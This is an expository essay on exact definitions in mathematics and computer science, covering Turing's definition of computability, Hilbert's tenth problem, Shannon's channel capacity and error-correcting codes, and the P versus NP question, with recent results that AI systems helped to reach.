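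An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had been too narrow. These are the functions you can build by Church's rules without the open-ended search. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost everything else that people calculate in practice. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that moves up a level at each step, from addition to multiplication to powers to towers of powers. A person could calculate any of its values by rote, but it grows faster than every primitive recursive function.

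There is a general way to refute a definition of this kind. Suppose we can list all of its functions, with instructions for calculating each one, and every calculation finishes. If we add 1 to the value of the first function at 1, the second at 2, and so on, we get the values of a function that we can calculate by rote but that differs from every function on the list. Turing considered a version of this argument against his own definition and explained why it fails. His list of machines includes some that get stuck, and to leave them out we would need the test that he had proved impossible. The argument that refutes narrower definitions therefore becomes a proof of undecidability when we apply it to his.

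This doesn't rule out some other error, and the best reply to Kreisel is Turing's 1936 analysis of what a person does when calculating. Turing supposed that the person writes on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and argued that a single row of squares is enough. The number of different symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would be too similar to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, which is why they can't immediately tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same. They change one symbol at a time and move their attention only a limited distance at each step. What they do next depends on the symbols they see and on their state of mind. For readers uneasy about counting states of mind, Turing noted that the person could stop at any point, leave a note explaining how to continue, and come back later. The note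 can replace the state of mind, and a Turing machine can do everything else in this description.

Kurt Gödel's reaction suggests how much this mattered. According to Church's letter of November 1935, Gödel thought Church's proposal was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel was not even convinced that his own concept of recursion, on which Church had drawn, covered every case. After reading Turing, he considered the matter settled. Turing's definition picks out the same functions as Church's, but Gödel could examine the assumptions behind it one by one.

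Several logicians have since turned such assumptions into axioms and derived versions of the thesis from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the question then becomes whether the axioms describe calculation correctly. Turing's student Robin Gandy thought that a genius might one day establish an entirely new sort of calculation. Whether the definition fits the aim is still a judgement, but a counterexample could overturn it, such as a function that people can calculate by rote and a Turing machine cannot. Ackermann found a counterexample of this kind for the primitive recursive functions within a few years, but nobody has found one for Turing's definition in ninety years.

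The answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question was no, and in the 1938 edition of their book they cut a sentence that had predicted a computational treatment of logical formulas. But the definition of an algorithm that Turing devised to answer the question became the foundation of computer science. His universal machine keeps instructions and data in one memory and has a mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions, which is the basic logical design of almost every modern computer. An exact definition also let people ask which narrower problems machines can decide and, later, how many steps they need. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Martin Davis's 1958 textbook, *Computability and Unsolvability*, did much to spread Turing's work.

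### The answer to the tenth problem

Davis also worked on the tenth problem. As Koymans (2026) recounts in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, mathematicians had begun looking for a negative answer once they understood the limits of Hilbert's programme. The 1936 results did not directly provide one, because polynomial equations are much simpler than arbitrary formulas of logic. Someone still had to show that such equations could express what a machine does.

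The proof compares two ways to describe a set of whole numbers. A set is listable if a machine can print its members one by one so that each eventually appears. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation with a number a and some unknowns has a whole-number solution exactly when a belongs to the set. The equation a = x² does this for the square numbers. Every Diophantine set is listable, because a machine can try all the values. Davis conjectured that every listable set is also Diophantine.

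In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved this for equations in which unknowns can also appear as exponents, as in 2ˣ. Robinson had already shown that unknowns as exponents are unnecessary if some polynomial equation can describe a quantity that grows roughly exponentially. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich met this condition with polynomial equations that link a Fibonacci number to its position in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Each number in the sequence after the first two is the sum of the two before it, and the numbers grow exponentially.

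We can number all the machines and consider the set of those that halt when they start with a blank tape. This set is listable, since we can run more and more machines for more and more steps and write down the number of each one that stops. By the 1970 theorem, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter a that has a solution exactly when machine a halts. A process of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore decide which machines halt, and no process can do that. *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers* (2026) shows that no such process exists even for equations with ten unknowns.

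### Other kinds of solution

Mathematicians then asked the same question about solutions in other number systems, such as the numbers a + b√−5 that caused trouble with factorization. These numbers form the ring of integers of a number field, which is the field's counterpart of the whole numbers. An equation without whole-number solutions may have solutions in the larger ring, so the negative answer does not carry over automatically. It does carry over if polynomial equations can pick out a copy of the whole numbers within the ring, because we can then restate any question about whole-number solutions as a question about solutions in the ring.

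One way to find such a copy uses elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2 with a rule for combining two solutions into a third. If we can reach every solution by combining a single solution P with itself, the solutions P, 2P, 3P and so on behave like the numbers 1, 2, 3. In the early 2000s Bjorn Poonen and others proved that such a curve is enough for a negative answer, provided the larger number system adds no new independent solutions. Alexandra Shlapentokh and her co-authors later weakened the requirements, but mathematicians could find suitable curves only for particular number fields.

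Koymans and Pagano (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, found enough of these elliptic curves to cover every number field. Alpöge, Bhargava, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Rank stability in quadratic extensions and Hilbert's tenth problem*, independently reached the same conclusion using higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Koymans and Pagano's theorem also covers every other infinite number system generated from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

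The fractions are not such a system, because no finite collection generates 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and all the rest. *Q∖Z is diophantine over Q with 7 unknowns* (July 2026) still listed their case as open. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof was part of a large set of results, each of which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

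Other people built on this proof within weeks. In *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) began by trying to understand it, and traced its main strategy to Thanases Pheidas, who had expected years earlier that the same pieces would solve the problem. OpenAI's preprint does not cite Pheidas's paper. In *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q*, Bhargava and Burungale (2026) then proved a stronger result, that a single polynomial equation can pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, without using two of the hardest ingredients in OpenAI's proof. Their result also refutes a conjecture of Barry Mazur, which implied that the fractional solutions of an equation cannot fall into infinitely many separate clusters, as the whole numbers do. OpenAI's proof left others a good deal to develop, perhaps because it completed a strategy that people already partly understood.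 The Fields medallists had feared that AI answers would leave others nothing to develop.

Mathematicians have not settled the question for solutions in number fields themselves, where a and b in an expression such as a + b√2 can be any fractions. Pasten and Vidaux (2026) prove in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* that the answer is negative for every field formed by adding one square root to the fractions, provided that a version of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, is true.

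## Shannon's definition of channel capacity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper, proved that messages can be sent through a noisy channel with almost no errors, without strengthening the signal or slowing transmission to almost nothing. Communication engineers at the time expected, as Shannon described, that reliability would require more power or less speed. They could send a stronger signal, or send everything several times so that the receiver could compare the copies. Each extra copy removes some errors, but removing nearly all of them seems to take an endless number of copies, which would bring the transmission rate down to almost nothing. Like Turing twelve years earlier, Shannon reached his result by defining something that people had talked about only loosely, in this case the amount of information that a noisy channel can carry.

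Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone system, and built on the work of two older engineers in the same company. In 1924 Harry Nyquist found that the speed of a telegraph line grows with the logarithm of the number of current levels the sender uses. In 1928 he showed that a line can carry at most 2W separate pulses per second if its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it passes, is W hertz. In the same year Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. If a message has n symbols and each could be any of s possibilities, there are sⁿ possible messages, so Hartley's measure is n log s, and a message twice as long contains twice as much information. But this measure treats every message as equally likely, and neither man's formulas show how much random noise reduces the rate at which a line can carry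 information.

### Information without meaning

Shannon divided a communication system into five parts. A source produces a message, an encoder turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal and may alter it at random, a decoder tries to recover the message, and someone at the other end receives it. He left out what the messages mean, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Engineers designing a telephone line don't know what people will say on it, so the line has to work for every message a caller might choose. The design depends only on which messages are possible and how likely each one is.

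Shannon treated English as a series of random choices. He generated text by picking each word at random according to how often it follows the previous word in English. One sample contains the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is close to a sentence. He estimated that the structure of the language determines about half of what we write and that we choose the rest freely.

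To measure how much a source produces, he defined its entropy. If the source chooses among symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If one symbol is certain, H is 0. If all s symbols are equally likely, H is log s, which is Hartley's measure.

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. A code that gives common letters shorter strings, such as 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, uses fewer binary digits on average than writing every letter with two. Its average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter, and Shannon proved that no code can have a lower average than the entropy.

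He also proved that any measure of uncertainty that meets three reasonable requirements must have this form, apart from the choice of unit. But he wrote that his theory didn't need this result, and that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their implications. Turing had defended his definition by analysing what a person does when calculating, whereas Shannon relied much more on the theorems he could prove with his definitions.

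### How much gets through

Noise takes some of the information away. Suppose we send 1,000 random binary digits per second and noise flips 1% of them. Fewer than 990 bits of information per second get through, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If noise flipped half of the digits, subtracting the errors would give 500 bits per second, although the receiver could do equally well by disconnecting the line and tossing a coin.

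Shannon therefore subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent. When the receiver sees a 0, the sender sent a 0 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01, and the entropy of these two possibilities is 0.081 bits. At 1,000 digits per second, the noise removes 81 bits per second and leaves 919. If noise flips half of the digits, the remaining uncertainty is one bit per digit, so the rate is correctly zero.

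Engineers now call the result of this subtraction the mutual information between the input X and the output Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains when we know Y. It depends on how the sender uses the channel. Someone who sends only zeros conveys nothing, however good the line is. So Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can give:

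C = max I(X; Y).

A channel that flips 11% of binary digits carries the most information when we send 0 and 1 equally often. The remaining uncertainty per digit is then 0.11 × log(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log(1/0.89), or about 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits. The capacity is therefore about 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits for each digit we send.

### The coding theorem

Shannon's coding theorem connects the formula for capacity to the engineering goal of reliable communication. For any transmission rate below capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as you like. No code can do this at a rate above capacity, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity.

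On the channel that flips 11% of digits, we could send each digit three times and decode by majority vote. The rate is 1/3. Decoding fails if noise flips two or three of the copies, which happens with probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%. Five copies lower the error to about 1.1% and the rate to 1/5. To get below one error in a million, we need 25 copies, which lowers the rate to 1/25. Engineers expected that rarer errors would require ever lower rates, but by the theorem, we can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below 1/2.

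In the proof, the encoder works on long blocks of the message rather than single digits, replacing each block with a longer string called a codeword. If each codeword has n digits, noise flips about 0.11n of them. Because the entropy of a flip is 0.5 bits, there are about 2^(n/2) likely patterns of flips, so any received string could plausibly have come from about 2^(n/2) different sent strings.

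Shannon then considered codes whose codewords we choose at random. A code with rate R has 2^(Rn) codewords, scattered among the 2ⁿ possible strings. The decoder looks for a codeword among the plausible strings. It will almost certainly find the right one there, and the expected number of wrong ones is about

2^(Rn) × 2^(n/2) / 2ⁿ = 2^((R − 1/2)n).

If R is less than 1/2, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the average error over all these random codes shrinks too. The codes can't all be worse than their average, so at least one must be as good as the average. Shannon pointed out that almost all of them must be nearly as good.

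For example, take codewords of 10,000 digits and a rate of 0.4, and let the decoder accept any codeword that differs from the received string in at most 1,250 places. Noise flips more than 1,250 digits in about one block in a million, and the chance that a wrong codeword is also within 1,250 places of the received string is less than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. Repetition needs 25 copies of each digit to be this reliable, so its rate is a tenth as high.

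Similar counting explains why we can't communicate reliably above capacity. Each codeword can arrive as any of about 2^(n/2) strings, and the decoder can tell codewords apart only if these groups hardly overlap. Since there are only 2ⁿ strings in all, there is room for about 2^(n/2) codewords, a rate of 1/2. Shannon gave a shorter argument. If a code could communicate reliably above capacity, the mutual information would exceed C, which is by definition its maximum.

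Shannon's formula needs less justification than Turing's definition did, because the two halves of his theorem establish that C is a good measure of what a channel can carry. Reliable communication is possible at rates below C and impossible at rates above it. We only have to judge whether the probabilities in the model describe the real channel.

### Approaching the limit

The proof gave engineers a target but no practical way to reach it. A decoder for the random code above would have to search a list of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ codewords. Shannon admitted that following his proof was generally impractical, and he suspected the reason was that it is hard to explicitly describe something that behaves like a random sequence. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) says that finding practical codes near capacity was the field's central objective for the next half century.

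Much of this work was on the Gaussian channel, where noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each signal. Its capacity is W log(1 + S/N) bits per second, where W is again the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Engineers describe a code by how much more power it needs than the theoretical minimum for its rate. They measure this gap in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of 2 and 10 dB is a factor of 10.

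The table uses figures from Costello and Forney. Each gap is for an error rate of about one in 100,000 digits, except the last, which is for one in a million.

| Method | Gap to the limit | Power needed, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6 times |
| Hamming code with 31 digits | 7.5 dB | 5.6 times |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
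| Low-density code, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

Shannon's 1948 paper includes a code by his colleague Richard Hamming. Each codeword has seven binary digits, and those in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message. The encoder chooses the other three so that the number of ones is even in each of three groups: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The decoder checks the groups in that order and writes 1 for odd and 0 for even. If noise has flipped one digit, the result is that digit's position in binary. For example, flipping digit 6 makes the first two groups odd but leaves the third even, which gives 110, or 6. Shannon described an artificial channel on which this code reaches capacity exactly, but on the Gaussian channel Hamming's codes save very little power.

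For about two decades, most coding theorists worked on a different exact problem. They tried to maximize a code's minimum distance, the number of places in which its two most similar codewords differ. If the minimum distance is 7, a decoder can correct any three errors. This work produced elegant algebra and some very useful codes, such as Reed-Solomon codes, which protected data from the Voyager probes and later music on compact discs. But maximizing minimum distance was a poor way to approach capacity. Minimum distance describes the worst case, and a few pairs of similar codewords do little harm if noise rarely turns one into the other. The algebraic decoders also rounded each received signal to 0 or 1 before decoding, which threw away information about how clear the signal was and worsened performance by 2 to 3 dB. Because theorists knew the capacity, they could still measure how far these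 codes fell short of it.

By 1971 some people thought coding theory was finished. At a workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon argued that coding theorists were a small, inbred group who had lost touch with reality. In response, Irwin Jacobs held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men were right, if we take Weldon to have meant algebraic coding.

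Robert Gallager had already developed a much better kind of code by 1962. His low-density parity-check codes use many checks like Hamming's, each on only a few digits. The decoder starts with a probability that each digit is 1, based on how clearly it arrived. For each check, the decoder then adjusts the probability of each digit to take account of the other digits in that check, and it repeats this process many times. The computers of the 1960s were too slow for this decoding, and almost everyone forgot about Gallager's codes for more than 30 years.

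In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, neither of whom had a doctorate, presented turbo codes with Punya Thitimajshima at a conference in Geneva. A turbo encoder encodes the message twice, the second time after shuffling its digits. Two decoders then take turns, each passing on only its new information about each digit so that the other doesn't count the same evidence twice. Turbo codes have poor minimum distances, but this matters only when errors are already very rare. Some people who heard about the results said that the team "must have made a 3 dB error", but other laboratories confirmed them within a year.

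Soon afterwards, David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Other researchers improved them by including some digits in many more checks than others, and by 2001 one such code needed less than 1% more power than Shannon's limit.

People kept working on this for so long partly because every improvement was useful. On a deep-space link, almost all the noise comes from the receiver and follows a bell curve, so the Gaussian model fits very well. Saving even a fraction of a decibel has scientific and economic value. When the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open, engineers reprogrammed the probe's computers with a stronger code, which saved about 10 dB compared with no code. A code that is 2.5 dB from the limit is already useful, whereas a partial proof of a theorem may not be.

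### From measurements to proof

Simulations had shown that these codes come very close to capacity, but as of 2006 researchers had proved that they could come arbitrarily close only on the erasure channel, which loses some digits and delivers the rest correctly. Erdal Arıkan introduced polar codes in 2009. According to *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015), they have been proved to reach capacity, with low complexity, on channels with binary inputs and symmetric noise, such as the one that flips 11% of digits.

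The idea is easiest to see on an erasure channel that loses half of the digits. To send two binary digits u and v, we transmit their sum, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and then v itself. The decoder needs both transmissions to recover u, so it fails with probability 3/4. If it already has u, it can recover v from either transmission, so it fails with probability only 1/4. Two equally bad uses of the channel have become a worse one and a better one, with an average failure probability of 1/2 as before. Combining two of the worse uses, and two of the better ones, in the same way gives failure probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. After many rounds, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the proportion of nearly perfect ones approaches the capacity. The encoder puts the message in those positions and fixed digits in the rest.

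Like Shannon's theorem, this result is asymptotic, so it holds for sufficiently long blocks but does not guarantee anything about blocks of a particular length. At practical lengths, Arıkan's original decoder did worse than those for turbo and low-density codes, and other people had to improve it. 5G phones now use low-density codes for data and polar codes for the short control messages they exchange with base stations.

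### What capacity leaves out

Capacity doesn't account for the computation a code requires, which is why Shannon could prove his theorem without a usable code and why so much work remained. It doesn't account for delay either. The code that came within 0.04 dB of the limit has blocks of 10 million digits. At 10,000 digits per second, the receiver would wait more than a quarter of an hour for one block, which might be acceptable for pictures from a space probe but not for a telephone call.

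A limit also applies only to a particular model of a channel. Engineers long treated a telephone line as a Gaussian channel with limited bandwidth. In 1994, a standard that some called the "ultimate modem standard" brought the line's speed to 28,800 bits per second, later raised to 33,600. From 1998, new standards let users send data directly over the telephone companies' digital network at 56,000 or 64,000 bits per second. These speeds did not contradict Shannon's theorem, because the old model no longer described the connection.

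With more than one sender or receiver, we can still define capacity exactly but often can't calculate it. In a broadcast channel, one sender transmits different messages to two receivers. Its capacity is a region, the set of pairs of rates at which both receivers can get their messages reliably. This definition refers to every possible code of every length. For one sender and one receiver, Shannon's formula reduces this to a calculation about a single use of the channel. Researchers have found similar formulas for some broadcast channels, including those where one receiver is stronger than the other, but *Second-Order Asymptotics for the Scalar Gaussian Broadcast Channel* (November 2026) still describes the general region as unknown.

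In 1979 Katalin Marton gave a formula for a set of achievable rates on a broadcast channel with two receivers, and for decades nobody knew whether the set included every achievable rate. Huang, Liu and Liu proved in *Sub-optimality of Marton's Inner Bound for the Two-Receiver Broadcast Channel* (August 2026) that it sometimes doesn't. We can treat two uses of a channel as one use of a larger channel. If Marton's formula always gave every achievable rate, the highest total rate for the larger channel would be exactly double the highest for the original. They constructed a channel for which the formula gives more than double, by about two millionths of a unit.

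Such a small difference is hard to find. Earlier researchers had tested a related conjecture on more than 10,000 channels of each of several sizes without finding a counterexample. At a conference in 2026, Chandra Nair, who had worked on the problem for years, asked Yanxiao Liu to search with AI. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude models, Huang and colleagues first refuted the related conjecture, then used each counterexample to guide the search for the next. They showed that Marton's formula is not the answer in general, but nobody has a formula to replace it.

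The capacity of the relay channel, in which a third station helps the sender reach the receiver, is also unknown. Another paper claimed to have found it, but Shiu (2026), in *Counterexample to a Proposed Capacity Characterization of the Relay Channel*, refuted the claim with an explicit channel. An exact definition of capacity makes such a refutation possible even when nobody can calculate the answer.

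*The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (Cioffi, 2026) gives a region for Gaussian channels in which several senders interfere with one another, but it changes the definition of the problem. Senders may coordinate their own signals within a stretch of fixed length, but not from one stretch to the next. Cioffi argues that engineers can choose longer stretches, and that interference with a pattern over time makes a different channel. Changing the definition this way is a little like Delta's monster-barring in Lakatos's classroom. The restriction may be sensible for designing equipment, but the usual definition doesn't include it, so the original problem remains open.

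### The bandwagon

Other people soon wanted to use Shannon's theory, and many misunderstood it. Pierce (1973) judged in *The Early Days of Information Theory* that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

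Shannon replied in 1956 with a short piece called "The Bandwagon". Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes his warning that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. Shannon had himself applied the theory beyond telephone lines, most notably to define perfect secrecy for ciphers. But secrecy, too, is about how much someone who sees a signal can learn about which message the sender chose.

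Shannon's measure of information leaves out meaning, which matters for many other questions about information. A coin toss and a jury's verdict that is equally likely to go either way both have an entropy of one bit. That is the right answer for a telegraph company, which needs one binary digit to send either result. But a psychologist who wants to know how the verdict affects the defendant also needs to know what the verdict means.

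## P versus NP

Turing's definition of an algorithm let people prove that no machine can solve certain problems. Many other problems can be solved by trying every possibility, but this can take longer than the age of the universe even on inputs of ordinary size. The P versus NP question is whether we can always avoid such a search when a proposed solution is quick to check.

Suppose Mark Zuckerberg asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The example comes from Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

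### What counts as quick

To make the question exact, someone had to define "quick". In 1965 Jack Edmonds and Alan Cobham independently proposed that an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n² or 5n³. Edmonds was working on how to pair up the points of a graph along its lines so that as many points as possible have a partner. Trying all the pairings is a finite method, so the problem already counted as solved by Turing's standard. Edmonds needed a way to explain why his algorithm, which took about n⁴ steps, was still an achievement.

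Cobham wanted to know whether multiplication is harder than addition no matter which method we use. He defined a class of functions without mentioning machines or steps, much as Church had done. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), another of Fortnow's posts, gives the definition. We start with a few simple functions, such as adding a digit to the end of a binary number. We may then use one function's output as another's input, or define a function by working through the digits of a number one at a time, as long as its values never exceed those of a function we already have. The resulting class contains exactly the functions that a machine can compute in polynomial time.

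At a billion steps per second, a polynomial algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes an input of length n = 100 in a thousandth of a second, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years. Doubling the computer's speed lets the exponential algorithm handle inputs one digit longer in the same time.

It's less obvious why the line should run between all polynomials and everything else. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though it is useless for any input longer than one digit, while one that takes 1.001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient even though it is very fast for inputs of length 1,000. Edmonds himself warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. Companies use the simplex method, for example, to plan production and transport. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponentially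 many steps, but companies kept using it because it was fast on the inputs they had. The first polynomial-time method for the same problem, from 1979, was slower in practice.

The main argument for polynomials is that they make the definition stable. Ordinary computers of different designs can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the same problems count as efficiently solvable on all of them. If an efficient algorithm uses another efficient algorithm as a step, the combination is efficient too. A limit of n² would have neither property. It also helped that when people found a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem they cared about, the exponent was usually small or soon became small.

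### Finding and checking

P is the set of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the set of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact definition. A question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker and a polynomial p such that the answer for an input x of length n is yes exactly when the checker accepts x together with some string y of length at most p(n). For the Facebook question, x is the network and y is the list of 300 names.

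Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore y and work out the answer itself. P versus NP is the problem of whether the reverse is true. NP requires proofs only for "yes" answers. If no 300 users are all friends with each other, nobody knows a short way to prove that in general.

Kurt Gödel had asked a version of this in March 1956, in a letter to John von Neumann, who was dying of cancer. Gödel wanted to know how fast a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of length n. A program can easily check a formal proof line by line, so this is a question about finding something that is easy to check. He noted that if about n or n² steps were enough, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. There is no known reply, and other researchers learned of the letter only in the 1980s. The problem was clear and important, but Gödel had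 not linked it to the search problems that other people were stuck on.

### Thousands of problems in one

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability, a problem in NP, is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Given a formula that combines variables with "and", "or" and "not", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true.

The proof resembles Turing's reduction from machines to logic. Every problem in NP has a machine that checks its proposed solutions in at most T steps. The proof describes a run of this machine with a formula whose variables stand for statements such as "after step 5, square 3 contains a 1". The formula requires that the tape starts with the input x, that every step follows the machine's table, and that the machine accepts at the end, but it leaves the squares for the proposed solution y open. Any assignment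 of true and false that satisfies the formula is a complete record of a successful check, including the solution. Turing needed formulas with "every" and "there is" because his machines could run forever, but a checker has only T steps and can reach only about T squares, so a formula of polynomial size can describe everything it does.

Cook's result also holds for a restricted version called 3-SAT. Here the formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must be true. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems about routes, schedules, packing and colouring are NP-complete. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published six such problems in 1973.

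One of the simplest reductions goes from 3-SAT to the independent set problem, which asks whether a graph has k points with no lines between them. Take the following three clauses:

1. x or y or z
2. not-x or not-y or z
3. not-x or y or not-z

We draw a point for each of the nine entries and join the three points of each clause to form a triangle. Then we draw a line between any two entries that contradict each other, such as x in the first clause and not-x in the second. There are six such pairs, and the triangles have nine lines, so the graph has 15 lines. We then ask whether the graph has three points with no lines between them.

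Such a set can contain only one point from each triangle, so it must contain exactly one entry from each clause. It can't contain both an entry and its negation, so we can make all the chosen entries true at once, which satisfies every clause. For example, y from the first clause, not-x from the second and y from the third have no lines between them. Choosing them makes y true and x false, and z can be either. In the other direction, if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, we can pick one true entry from each clause and get three points with no lines between them. The same construction works for any number of clauses, so a fast algorithm for independent set would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and hence for all of NP.

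If we erase every line in the graph and draw one wherever there was none, a set with no lines between its members becomes a set in which every pair is joined. Finding such a set is the Facebook problem, so that problem is NP-complete too. Each new reduction can start from any problem already known to be NP-complete, and Fortnow puts the number of such problems at tens of thousands. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), Gasarch's post about a textbook he co-wrote, mentions one of them, deciding whether a player of the board game Settlers of Catan can win on the next turn.

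Before 1971, someone who failed to find a fast algorithm for scheduling had learned little about colouring maps. Afterwards, a failure on any of these problems was evidence about all of them. I think this is the main reason a field formed around P versus NP and not around Gödel's letter.

### Proofs that cannot work

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but proving it means ruling out every possible polynomial-time algorithm for some problem in NP. The obvious tool is diagonalization, which Turing used in his halting argument to construct a machine that runs other machines and does the opposite of what they do. Perhaps we could similarly construct a problem in NP on which every polynomial-time algorithm gives at least one wrong answer.

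In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonalization alone can't settle P versus NP. Suppose every machine can use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of one particular kind in a single step. Turing's argument still works with any oracle, because it runs other machines without looking at how they work. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP. The first answers such hard questions that it can do all the searching itself. The second stores binary strings, and the problem is to decide whether it holds one of length n. Anyone who has the string can confirm it with one question, but someone without it may have to ask about all 2ⁿ possibilities. A proof that works with every oracle would contradict one of these two cases, so it can't settle P versus NP, a limit known as the relativization barrier.

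In the 1980s researchers tried to prove that P ≠ NP by studying circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If P = NP, every problem in NP has circuits of polynomial size, so it would be enough to find one problem that doesn't. They found such problems for several restricted kinds of circuit. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that these proofs had the same form. Each used a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit of the restricted kind has, and that can be tested quickly from a function's table of outputs. A property like this for unrestricted circuits would give an efficient test to distinguish functions with small circuits from random ones. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish in this way. If they are right, no "natural proof" of this form can work for unrestricted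 circuits.

Around 1990, work on interactive proofs produced theorems that get past the relativization barrier. Their proofs turn a formula into a polynomial, for example by writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x, and then evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method, too, is not enough to settle P versus NP, even combined with diagonalization. They called this barrier algebrization. It is much like relativization, except that machines may also query a polynomial version of the oracle.

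The barriers are unusual partial results. None of them makes P ≠ NP more or less likely, but researchers can use them to decide which ideas to give up, and readers can use them to find flaws in a claimed proof quickly. Gasarch remarks in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that people would like to prove that all known techniques fail, so they would know to look for new ones. However, the barriers cover only techniques that someone has defined.

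### The Unique Games Conjecture

Researchers couldn't prove that particular problems are hard, so they proved many results that depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm exists for some task. The best-known assumption is P ≠ NP, but some questions seemed to need stronger ones. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in several of these stronger assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. AI systems settled four prominent ones in October 2026.

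| Assumption | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Certain problems are hard even to solve approximately | Proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted |
| 3SUM conjecture | Finding three of n numbers that add up to 0 takes about n² steps | Refuted, n^1.9992 is enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths conjecture | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | Refuted for whole-number distances, n^2.9995 is enough |

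Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each with a fixed number of possible values, and constraints that each link two variables. Under each constraint, the value of either variable determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, we can easily find values that satisfy them by trying each value for one variable and working out the rest. This method doesn't work if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, since we don't know which ones. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which no more than 1% can. He conjectured the same for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

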